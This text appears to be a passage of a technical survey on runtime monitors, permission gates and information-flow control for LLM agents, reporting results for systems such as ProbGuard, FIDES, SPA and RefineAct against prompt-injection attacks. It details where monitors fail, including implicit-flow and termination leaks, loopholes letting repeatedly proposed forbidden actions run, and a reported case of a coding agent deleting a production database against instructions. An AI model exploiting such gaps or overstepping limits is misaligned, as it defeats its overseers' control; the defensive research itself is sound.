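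Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. These caught 87.26% of the risky code. For the household robot, their precision was 95.56% but their recall was only 70.96%, so they missed nearly three in ten dangerous cases. Some rules were too narrow, treating only the files named in the examples as sensitive. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. One driving rule made a car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which can create a new hazard even when the monitor has correctly detected one. The researchers' own rule instead adjusted the car's following and yielding distances.

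Evaluating the conditions added little delay. It took one to three milliseconds, while runs averaged 25.4 seconds for the programming agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot.

### Deciding permissions before any effect

AgentSpec leaves much of the surrounding machinery to the agent framework. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes that machinery for programming agents, covering how the harness turns a model's output into calls, the order in which it checks them, and what it records. Different companies' models request tools in different formats, sometimes in fragments. Metis assembles the fragments into typed events with a common structure. A tool call always has an identifier, a tool name and a structured input. A single permission gate returns allow, ask or deny.

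The gate applies its checks in a fixed order, and the first one that settles the matter decides:

1. If the agent is in planning mode, the gate refuses changes, even if the user approved such changes earlier.
2. Checks on protected paths and secrets come next, and ordinary rules cannot override them.
3. The user's rules follow, ranked by authority and then by how recent they are.
4. The gate checks whether the call stays within the permitted folders.
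5. If nothing has settled the question, the default for the current mode applies.

When a model requests several calls at once, Metis resolves every question for the user before any call takes effect. Otherwise, a user might refuse the second call after the first had already made a change that was useful only with the second.

Tools also declare whether their calls can safely overlap. In 30 paired tests of five calls each, using these declarations to run safe calls in parallel reduced the median time from 26.0 milliseconds, when calls ran one after another, to 14.1. This difference does not show how long permission checks take. In a separate test, the gate made the right decision in all ten cases, one permitted and one forbidden for each of five ways to invoke a tool. Yu wrote the cases by hand and did not execute the actions. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten correct decisions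 would be compatible with an error rate of about a quarter.

Like an effect system, Metis has to rely on what outside tools declare. If a tool declares itself read-only but writes a file, the write could also collide with another call running at the same time.

### Estimating the chance of trouble

An agent can break a rule without making a forbidden call. Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It puts water on to boil, and the user then asks for help with the groceries. Turning on the stove and carrying groceries are both allowed. The violation occurs when the agent has been away from the kitchen for more than ten minutes, and by then a monitor has no call to block.

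*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, instead estimates whether a run is heading towards a violation. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, which in one example are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. In that example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. To avoid treating a rare move as impossible, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every move the expert considers feasible.

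The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of staying safe from state *s* is

*P*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) · *P*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′ and *p*(*s*′ | *s*) is the estimated chance of moving there. *P* is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in a state from which the agent can never reach an unsafe one. The monitor intervenes when *P* falls below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. In one illustration, the agent plans to leave the kitchen, *P* is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before it goes.

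The household tests compared such warnings with stopping the agent:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the model prevented almost all unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the work. Warning the model prevented more unsafe runs and let it finish more work than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. But a warning works only if the model acts on it, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

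ProbGuard's forecasts also raise false alarms. In tests on a driving system that does not use a language model, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms in safe runs. Warnings at that threshold came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in one scenario only a hundredth of a second before. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.7, ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but every safe scenario also set off an alarm.

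The probabilities are rough estimates, based on 30 recorded runs for each scenario. The researchers calculate that an estimate within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The chain also includes only the facts an expert chose, so more runs will not correct the estimate if the danger depends on something the expert left out. Once ProbGuard has computed and stored the probabilities for each state, a check takes less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent.

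### Fixed rules and model judges

A rule can check an email's recipient against a directory, but it can't reliably tell whether the email hints at a secret price. Developers often have a second language model judge such questions. The more a decision depends on meaning, the greater the model's advantage over fixed rules. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested both methods on a set of actions in which most attacks depended on meaning. Fixed rules were right 48.1% of the time, while four model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

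Rules that use surface patterns to detect bad intent can do even worse. In *StepShield* (2026), a pattern-based guard caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. A model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and flagged 5.6% of harmless behaviour. Rogue behaviour made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the pattern guard's. If only one case in a thousand were rogue, which may be closer to ordinary use, fewer than 2% of the judge's alerts would be correct.

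Judges are also much slower. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into fixed rules once, with the help of a language model, and then takes about three microseconds per decision. The model verifier it was compared with needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations, one for each decision that would change something. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the delay per task for robot agents. AgentSpec added almost no delay, a single specialised model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that used a language model for several steps added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

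A faster check may still leave more tasks unfinished. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared its gate, which uses an editable tree of policies, with a separate model judge. Both stopped every attack in the test. The gate reviewed a normal task in 1.33 seconds on average, compared with 4.80 seconds for the judge. But the agent completed only 51 of 64 normal tasks with the gate, compared with 57 with the judge. The gate refused 25 proposed actions in ten normal tasks. Some of those refusals may have been right, since an agent can make a mistake during a harmless task.

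Most designs combine the two, and how they do so affects error rates and speed. *AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier paper on the same system, tested sending every action that the rules had not blocked to a judge. Missed attacks fell about tenfold, but on one set of 630 actions the false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 4.8%, and each judged action took about 1.6 seconds instead of two milliseconds. In the follow-up, the judge intervened only when its confidence was high. On an independent set of 630 actions, missed attacks fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%.

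Fixed rules also have the practical advantage of always giving the same answer to the same input. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applied a rule-based check to 2,975 tool calls, both after the runs and in a simulation of live use, and the check made the same decision on every call in both settings. A developer can therefore try a new rule on last month's logs before switching it on. However, the logs cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and *NOMOS* reports that refused agents make new plans and may try again. A consistent rule can also be wrong. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, executable rules do not prove that the policy is complete, and one missing exception can produce a wrong decision every time that exception should apply.

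### Harm that is complete before anyone recognises it

A monitor has no record of the branches the agent did not take, and it cannot detect a permitted call's effects until the tool has run. Two of AgentSpec's three checkpoints come after an action has finished, so they can keep a bad result from influencing the next step but cannot prevent the action that produced it.

*LEANGUARD* takes the cautious approach of refusing any call whose effects it cannot predict. In one set of tests, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as a general shell. This policy removes a source of unexpected harm but also blocks some legitimate work, because programming agents use the shell for much of what they do.

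The alternative is to allow the call and examine the result, which is reasonable if somebody can reverse the damage. A user can usually undo a bad edit to a file, but cannot undo sending the contract to a stranger once the stranger can read it. Even a correct alarm a second later can only help the user limit the consequences, for example by warning the other party to the contract.

### Undoing actions

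Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Yu tested this by having a tool write to a file and then fail. Metis correctly recorded the failure, but the partial change remained. For the kinds of failure it supports, Metis guarantees only that each accepted call has a recorded result.

A related problem arises if the process stops after the model has requested a call but before the harness has saved the result. Metis later adds a placeholder marking the call as interrupted, which lets the conversation continue but does not show whether the tool ran. In the contract plan, the email to Bob may or may not have gone out, so he could receive two copies if the agent tries again or none if it does not. The harness would have to query the mail server to find out whether the email was sent.

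If an action changes only storage that the harness controls, a developer can save a copy of that storage beforehand and restore it afterwards. Giving a programming agent its own copy of a repository serves the same purpose, though Yu notes that this does not isolate network access or the rest of the machine. Restoring an old copy erases any good changes made since, including other people's, so the harness has to save copies often or keep each agent's work separate.

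For actions outside that storage, the usual substitute is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. Researchers who study long-running database transactions have used this method for decades. An agent can cancel a booking or refund a payment, and such a response would fit naturally among AgentSpec's predefined actions. But someone has to write the compensating action in advance, and it may fail or come too late, such as after the free cancellation deadline. It may also be incomplete, since a second email asking Bob to ignore the first does not remove the price from his inbox.

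## Information flows that each approach misses

A monitor can search the contract summary for a secret price before the email to Bob goes out. The search misses secrets that aren't in the text. For example, if the agent emails Bob only when the contract has a termination clause, receiving the email can tell Bob that the clause exists. Information-flow control covers both cases by labeling every value and deriving each new value's label from whatever influenced it. A checker can do this for a whole program in advance, or a monitor can do it during a run.

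### Explicit flows, implicit flows and noninterference

In an explicit flow, a program copies a value, or something computed from it, into another variable, as in `public = secret`. In an implicit flow, the value determines which branch the program takes, as in `if secret: public = 1`. The second program copies only the number 1, but anyone who reads `public` afterwards can learn something about `secret`.

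Noninterference rules out both. Sabelfeld and Russo (2009), in *From dynamic to static and back*, state it for two runs of the same program *c*, which start with memories *m*₁ and *m*₂:

low(*m*₁) = low(*m*₂) ⇒ low(*c*(*m*₁)) = low(*c*(*m*₂)).

Here low keeps only the public variables, and *c*(*m*) is the memory when the program finishes. Two runs that agree on the public values at the start must also agree on them at the end, whatever the secrets were. The formula applies only if both runs finish, so this version is called termination-insensitive noninterference.

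### The label lattice

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so public ⊑ secret allows public data to go wherever secret data may go, but not the reverse. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A value computed from several others gets the join of their labels.

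Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe several lattices that suit agents:

| What the label records | Possible labels | Join of two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | public ⊑ secret | secret if either is secret |
| Trust | trusted ⊑ untrusted | untrusted if either is untrusted |
| Who may read the value | sets of people | the people in both sets |
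| Who may have written it | sets of people | the people in either set |

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the contract, but only Ann and Carol may read the price list, then only Ann and Carol may read a summary of both. One label can also record both secrecy and trust.

A static check needs a further rule for branches. It keeps a label called *pc*, for program counter, that records which conditions led to the current line. On entering either branch of a condition, the checker joins the condition's label to *pc*, and on leaving it restores the old value. It accepts an assignment `x = e` only if

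label(*e*) ⊔ *pc* ⊑ label(*x*).

The checker rejects `if secret: public = 1` because *pc* is secret inside the branch, even though the number 1 is public. It applies the rule to both branches because it can't determine which one will run.

### Four lines that copy a secret

This rule causes false alarms because it assumes that a variable's label never changes. For example, it rejects the program `secret = 0` followed by `if secret: public = 1`, which is harmless because the first line erases the secret. A flow-sensitive analysis avoids this false alarm by letting labels change. It accepts every assignment, gives the assigned variable the label label(*e*) ⊔ *pc*, and checks labels when the program outputs something.

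Changing labels cause trouble for a monitor. Birgisson, Hedin and Sabelfeld, in *Boosting the Permissiveness of Dynamic Information-Flow Tracking by Testing*, use this program, in which `secret` is 0 or 1:

```
public = 1
temp = 0
if secret: temp = 1
if not temp: public = 0
```

The program copies `secret` into `public`. Suppose a monitor follows the flow-sensitive rule, but only for lines that actually run. The table gives the value and label after each line, along with the labels that a static analysis computes:

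| Line | Run with `secret` = 1 | Run with `secret` = 0 | Static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `public` is 1, public | `public` is 1, public | `public` is public |
| 2 | `temp` is 0, public | `temp` is 0, public | `temp` is public |
| 3 | branch runs: `temp` is 1, secret | branch skipped: `temp` is 0, public | `temp` is secret |
| 4 | branch skipped: `public` is 1, public | branch runs: `public` is 0, public | `public` is secret |

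In the run with `secret` = 1, the monitor marks `temp` as secret. The program then tests `temp` and skips the last assignment, so the label on `public` never changes. In the other run, the program skips the assignment to `temp`, which stays public, so the last assignment appears to depend only on public data. Both runs end with a copy of the secret labeled public. The static analysis avoids this mistake because it includes both assignments, regardless of which one runs.

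An agent can leak information in the same way without any programming trick. Suppose it sets a reminder if the contract has a termination clause. Later it checks its reminders, finds none, and emails Bob that no action is necessary. A monitor has no reminder to label in that run. Birgisson and colleagues found the same difficulty with data structures, where the absence of a field can reveal a secret, and solved it by labeling the structure as a whole.

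### When a monitor is as good as a static check

Sabelfeld and Russo proved that monitors can handle implicit flows if every variable keeps a fixed label. Security researchers had long thought monitors were poorly suited to these flows, because a single run does not show what would have happened on other paths. Sabelfeld and Russo's monitor keeps a stack of the labels of all the conditions the run is currently inside, and it stops the program before any assignment to a public variable inside a secret branch.

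The monitor turns an implicit flow into a termination leak, in which an observer learns something from whether the program finishes. With `if secret: public = 1`, the monitor stops the run if `secret` is 1 and lets it finish if `secret` is 0. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows this leak because it compares only finished runs, and here no two finished runs differ in their public results.

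A termination leak usually carries far less information than an unmonitored implicit flow. Without a monitor, a program can put an implicit flow in a loop and copy a long secret bit by bit, whereas a monitor ends the run at the first forbidden assignment. An attacker who relies on termination leaks cannot extract a uniformly random secret in time polynomial in its length. This limit helps protect a password, but one stopped run can still reveal a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the contract has a termination clause.

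The monitor never interferes with a program that the static check accepts, and it also accepts runs of some programs that the static check rejects. For example, a program might copy a secret only if a number is greater than itself. The monitor lets every run finish because the copy can never happen, but the static check rejects the program because it contains the copy.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no monitor can detect violations of a rule about pairs of runs without false alarms. The monitor enforces a stricter rule, "no public assignment in a secret branch", so it raises a false alarm when it stops a program that assigns the same value in both branches.

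### When labels may change

The result does not hold when labels can change. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, Russo and Sabelfeld (2010) call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions do not depend on upcoming code or on code in a branch that the run skips. They prove that no sound monitor of this kind can accept, without altering it, every run of every program that a standard flow-sensitive static analysis accepts.

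The proof uses a program much like the one above. Add a last line that prints `public`, and consider a monitor that is purely dynamic and accepts everything the static analysis accepts:

- With `secret` = 1, the run skips the assignment in line 4. Replace that assignment with an instruction that does nothing. The static analysis accepts the new program, because `public` no longer depends on the secret, so the monitor must let it print 1. The monitor's decisions do not depend on skipped code, so it must also let the original program print 1.
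- With `secret` = 0, the run skips the assignment in line 3. Replace that one instead. The static analysis accepts this program too, because `temp` no longer depends on the secret, so the monitor must let it print 0. By the same argument, it must let the original program print 0.

The monitor therefore allows both runs of the original program, and both print the secret. While working on the theorem, Russo and Sabelfeld discovered that an earlier published method for tracking flows had this flaw.

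### Three ways to repair a monitor

Under the theorem, a monitor must either stop some programs that a static analysis would accept or read code that does not run.

The simplest repair is called no-sensitive-upgrade. The monitor stops the program whenever a line inside a secret branch would change a public variable's label to secret. In the four-line program, it stops the run with `secret` = 1 at line 3. It would also stop a program that sets `temp` in a secret branch and never uses it afterward, although nothing could leak.

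In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, Austin and Flanagan describe a monitor that stops the program later. It gives `temp` a third label, "partially leaked", meaning the value is secret but may carry a public label in some other run. The program continues until it tests `temp` in line 4, where the monitor stops it. A program that never tests the variable can finish. A programmer can also let the program continue past line 4 by inserting an annotation just before the test that marks `temp` as secret in every run.

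Tools can find many of the places that need annotations. Birgisson and colleagues run the monitored program on random inputs and insert an annotation wherever the monitor stops it. They keep the monitor on afterwards, so a place that the tests missed causes an unnecessary stop rather than a leak.

The third repair is a hybrid monitor, which runs a small static analysis during execution. In Russo and Sabelfeld's version, when the program branches on a secret, the monitor scans the skipped branch and marks as secret any variable that branch could have changed. With `secret` = 0, the monitor finds `temp = 1` in the skipped branch and marks `temp` as secret, so `public` becomes secret in line 4. With `secret` = 1, it finds `public = 0` in the skipped branch of line 4 and marks `public` as secret, so both runs end with the correct label.

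Hedin, Bello and Sabelfeld, in *Value-sensitive Hybrid Information Flow Control for a JavaScript-like Language*, extend this to a language whose programs can create code and add fields to objects as they run. Their monitor calls the static analysis just before each branch on secret data, so the analysis can use the public values computed so far. The monitor still enforces the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which prevents leaks when the static analysis skips something it cannot work out. They prove that the hybrid accepts everything their static analysis accepts. It does not always accept more than a purely dynamic monitor, though it did better on patterns they had observed on real web pages.

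### When the branch is inside a model

Hybrid monitors need the text of the branch that did not run, which is available when the plan is written as code. If a model instead chooses each call after reading the previous result, the alternatives are whatever it would have written had that result been different, and no analysis can list them.

Costa and colleagues conclude that full noninterference would be too restrictive for such agents. It would in effect ban every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent has called a tool that may read secret data. The two-state automaton described earlier enforces this kind of ban.

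Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers copied data but not information revealed by the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent checks whether a contract has a termination clause and, if it does, sends Bob a public brochure. The confidentiality policy compares the brochure's label with the recipient and allows the call because Bob may read public documents. Bob can still infer from receiving the brochure that the clause exists. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can observe the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount this way.

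### Labels and plain text

Even copied data is hard to track through a language model. A monitor can identify exactly which values a program added to produce a sum, but any part of a model's context may have influenced a sentence it writes. The safe choice is to label the sentence with the join of the labels on everything the model has read, which means that one email from a stranger makes every later tool call untrusted.

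Labels are also lost when data enters the model's context. A harness can store a bank account number with a label, but in a prompt the number is ordinary text. If the model copies it into a tool call, the digits don't show whether they came from the user or from an attacker's invoice. The harness can give the number the label of the whole context, which is safe but restrictive, or treat it as the model's own text, which hides its possibly untrusted origin.

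Some researchers try to identify which messages influenced a response. According to Costa and colleagues, one method regenerates the response from only those messages, so the new response can carry a less restrictive label. The more common approach is to keep restricted text out of the context.

### How FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a runtime monitor with labels for secrecy and trust. Microsoft (2026) added it to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. It handles each tool result as follows:

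1. Each part of the result arrives with a label. For an email, the sender's address and the body can have different ones.
2. If a part has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool or, as in Willison's pattern, to a quarantined model. It can also inspect the contents, in which case the context takes on the variable's label.
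4. Before each call, FIDES checks two policies. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model plan as it goes. If the model inspects an untrusted email, it can continue, but with fewer tools available.

FIDES can also restrict how much an answer reveals. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no, so it requests that type of answer. FIDES records the type in the label, and a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no but block untrusted text. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

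Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The following table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked. The basic agent puts everything it reads into its context:

| Agent | Policies | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
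| FIDES | on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The first two rows show how much spreading labels reduces performance. With policies on, the basic agent's average across the four domains fell from 84% to 42%, while FIDES fell only from 61% to 50%. Most of FIDES's loss came before policies were turned on, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or used them badly. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better and completed 68% of travel tasks with policies on, compared with GPT-4o's 41%.

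Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The experiments did not test the whole design, since FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was secret, and did not use the restricted answer types.

In one task, an agent stayed within the rules by reading less. The user asked for a password change if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines because they were untrusted. GPT-4o did not inspect them and judged the transactions by their amounts. It considered a large one suspicious and changed the password. Because it had not read the subject lines, the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

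### SPA checks labels before the plan runs

A label on a value is of little use if it is lost between requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put their own bank account on the invoice. If Tuesday's planning model reads the saved invoice, it may follow a hidden instruction, or it might copy the account number into its plan. SPA gives any text in a plan the same label as the user's request, so it would treat the attacker's number as the user's own.

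SPA therefore stores each result as a value, its label and a description. The planning model receives only the description, which an earlier planning model wrote before the value existed. If the new plan needs the value, it must include a retrieval step, which restores the original label.

For each request, the planning model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A static check applies the *pc* rule to the plan before any tool runs. If the plan emails Bob only when a secret contract contains a termination clause, *pc* is secret inside that branch. The check therefore rejects the plan unless the email tool is allowed to receive secret data, whereas FIDES lets this implicit flow through.

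The four-line program cannot be written in SPA's language, because a variable set inside a branch does not exist outside it. A plan could try to get the same effect by saving a file in one branch and reading it afterwards. Whether that leaks information depends on the labels the operator has given the file tools.

Because SPA decides in advance, it has to set its limits for each tool, not for each recipient. It can allow or forbid the email tool to carry confidential text, but it cannot allow this for Ann and forbid it for Bob unless someone defines separate tools. FIDES can compare the actual recipient with the list of readers. SPA also combines the labels of all of a tool's arguments, so if the email tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects an email to a trusted address when the body contains even one untrusted sentence.

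Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into two to five requests. The model was gpt-5.4-nano:

| Test | Label check | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label check reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks, much as CaMeL's policies did in the tests by Garby and colleagues. With one request, only four of 949 attacks succeeded even without the check, because the model had written its plan before reading anything from the attacker. At least two of the successes in the last row were probably scoring errors, since SPA had rejected the plans involved.

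In the single-request test, about 53% of runs ended when the label check rejected the plan, usually because the plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that required trusted input. SPA does not explain the rejection to the planning model or let it try again, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent a model from revising an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT instead returns each counterexample for repair. A second attempt might recover some of SPA's lost tasks, but not those that cannot be done without untrusted data.

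Storing labels across requests worked well with the label check on, as later plans retrieved the right stored value in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had saved one. The security of this storage is largely untested because the attacks mostly planted instructions for immediate use. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the researchers exposed stored values to the planning model and switched off the label check.

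### Timing, termination and refusals

Both kinds of check use a simplified model of what an outsider can observe. TACIT and FIDES leave out timing, and SPA excludes side channels in the hardware and software it relies on. FIDES also leaves out network packet length, so someone watching the encrypted traffic may notice when the agent writes a longer summary. A tool could hide such differences with delays and padding, but no label in either system would show that these are needed.

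Static checking also misses termination leaks. SPA stops a plan if a tool fails or an expected field is missing. For example, a plan might look up the termination date in a secret contract and then send Bob an unrelated public notice. The second step does not use the date and is not inside a branch, so the published rules allow it. But if the contract has no termination date, the plan may stop at the first step and never send Bob the notice. Treating every step that might fail as a branch would prevent this leak, but *pc* would then stay secret after almost any use of a secret.

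A refusal can reveal information. Suppose a stranger asks an agent for the company's redundancy plan, and the agent replies that a policy prevents it from sharing that file. The policy has protected the file's contents, but the stranger now has reason to think it exists. A static rejection is safer in this respect. SPA rejects a plan before running any of its steps, so the rejection cannot depend on what those steps would have read.

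Replacing forbidden output with a harmless value can still leak a secret. Russo and Sabelfeld consider a monitor that prints 0 in place of any forbidden output. In `if secret: output(1)`, the 0 appears only when `secret` is true, so it reveals the secret. They therefore suppress all output inside branches that depend on a secret.

SPA seems to have this problem when it displays results to a user. If the user isn't allowed to see an item, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker. Under the published algorithm, a marker inside a branch appears only when that branch runs, so the marker would reveal the outcome of a secret condition.

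### Misleading text with the right label

Labels record where text came from and who may read it, but not whether it is true. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes a model summarizing a contract to report a notice period of 30 days instead of 90. The summary will pass every check if it goes to an approved recipient and the policy allows untrusted text in the message body.

Costa and colleagues did not count such cases as successful attacks. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with policies on, but after reading through the results, the researchers excluded calls that FIDES had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. "No successful attacks" therefore means that no attack broke the policy. A stricter policy could require the text of every message to be trusted, but the agent could then no longer send anyone a summary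 of an outside email.

Label checks can also miss a harmful message built from harmless pieces of information. The join of two public labels is public, so a label check would allow an agent to combine a director's published travel dates with a public list of company offices, which may reveal an unannounced merger.

### Deliberate release

Strict noninterference would forbid much of what people want from an agent. If Bob is not on the contract's list of readers, the agent may not send him the summary, even if the user asks it to. Deliberately relaxing a secrecy label is called declassification. For example, the scheduling rule that Pandey and colleagues tested lets an assistant reveal when the user is free but not why she is busy.

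Robust declassification requires that an attacker's text not influence the decision to release information. Costa and colleagues get this effect if they enforce only their policy on trusted actions. The agent can then email someone outside the list of readers, provided that it has read nothing untrusted. They assume that such a release is intentional. This is reasonable when the user typed the instruction, but the model may misread the instruction and release information by mistake, even without an attacker.

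Neither static checking nor runtime monitoring can decide whether a release of information is proper. A static check can find every step in a plan that would release something, and a monitor can show the user the exact text and recipient. But whether the recipient should have that text may depend on whether they have signed a confidentiality agreement, or on what the user has promised other people. Those facts are in neither the plan nor the trace. If someone records them in a directory, a check can consult it, but whoever maintains the directory is then making the judgement.

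*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, presents Prudentia, an agent whose model is given the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, a decision that Randori left to the model. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The researchers considered a similar option for declassification but left it out, arguing that whether it is right to share private information depends on the situation, so the user should approve each call.

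With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals or endorsements in the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. These counts are for a user who says yes every time and is right to do so. A mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval, because a user who overlooks a planted instruction in the email gives it the same authority as their own request.

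Designers can also keep each release small, as FIDES does with yes-or-no answers. But this limits only each individual answer, and 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one value among a million. An agent that may reveal whether a secret price is above any given figure can therefore reveal the price itself over several answers. A monitor can count the answers and stop after a fixed number, and a static check can enforce the same limit on a plan without loops. The people who own the contract have to decide how many answers about the price Bob may have.

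## When the declared plan and reality differ

Even if a checker has correctly proved that the contract plan obeys every rule on its list, the plan can still do harm. The proof covers only the declaration, which may not match what the user wanted, what the tools do, or the facts when the agent acts. The user may have wanted Bob to receive a summary without the price, but nobody wrote that down as a rule. `read_file` may leave a copy of the contract that its description does not mention. Bob may have changed jobs an hour after the checker accepted him as a recipient.

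### Turning a request into rules

Users state their wishes in ordinary words, so a language model usually has to translate them into rules that a checker can process. Ordinary code can test whether the rules have valid syntax and name only tools that exist, but not whether they match what the user meant. CaMeLoT's extraction step has the same limit.

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives rules from the request and enforces them while the agent works. The paper starts from an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's production database. The user had told the agent not to make destructive changes without permission, but that instruction was only text in a prompt, and no software checked the agent's actions against it.

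RefineAct has three stages:

1. A language model turns the request into a single goal with parameters and constraints. It writes them in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules. If the syntax is wrong, the model can try again up to three times.
2. A second model call breaks the goal into tool calls. Each call has a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which should hold after it. The model also lists dangerous pieces of text, such as the file-deletion command `rm -rf`.
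3. During the run, a Prolog program compares each proposed action with this plan. It approves the action, approves it subject to the user's confirmation, returns it for revision, or rejects it.

The paper's running example shows how a plan can lose a condition from the user's request. The user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The first stage records the threshold, but the second produces a plan that checks the balance and then makes the transfer, with the precondition `balance_known(B)`. That precondition requires only that the agent know the balance, not that the balance exceed $1,000. If the account held $600, the transfer would meet its precondition, and only the user's confirmation could stop it.

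RefineAct's test for whether a task is finished makes the error worse. It lets the agent finish only when the last step's postcondition holds, which in this plan means the transfer is complete. With $600 in the account, the agent should stop without transferring anything, but RefineAct would block it from finishing and suggest the transfer as the missing step. Batole and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their verifier enforces the specification even where it differs from the user's goal.

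A static check would not find the lost condition either, because both kinds of check compare actions with the rules they have. A person might find it by reading the rules. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore require the user or a trusted policy service to approve the structured version of a request before it takes effect. This is practical for a rule about a bank balance, but most users could not review a page of Prolog.

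### RefineAct's results

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Overall, the share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The table's last column gives the share of returned actions that the agent turned into approved ones within three attempts.

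| Kind of agent | Tasks | Failures without checks | Failures with RefineAct | Successful revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 31 | 88% | 40% | 95% |
| Communication | 17 | 77% | 30% | 55% |
| Data management | 41 | 61% | 30% | 78% |
| Finance | 30 | 74% | 47% | 71% |
| Smart home and robots | 25 | 84% | 48% | 51% |

Development agents improved the most, probably because the text of a destructive command often shows that it is destructive. Finance and robot tasks depend more on conditions that the model omitted, such as who owns an account or what state a device is in.

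The verifier mostly dealt with the order of steps. Of 1,081 proposed actions, it rejected only 10 outright but returned 292 for revision, because a precondition did not hold or the agent had declared the task finished too early. In 94 of those 292 cases, the agent failed to produce an acceptable action in three attempts. RefineAct then ends the run if the agent was trying to finish, and otherwise lets the last proposed action go ahead. The published description makes no exception for commands listed as catastrophic, so an agent that kept proposing a forbidden action could eventually carry it out.

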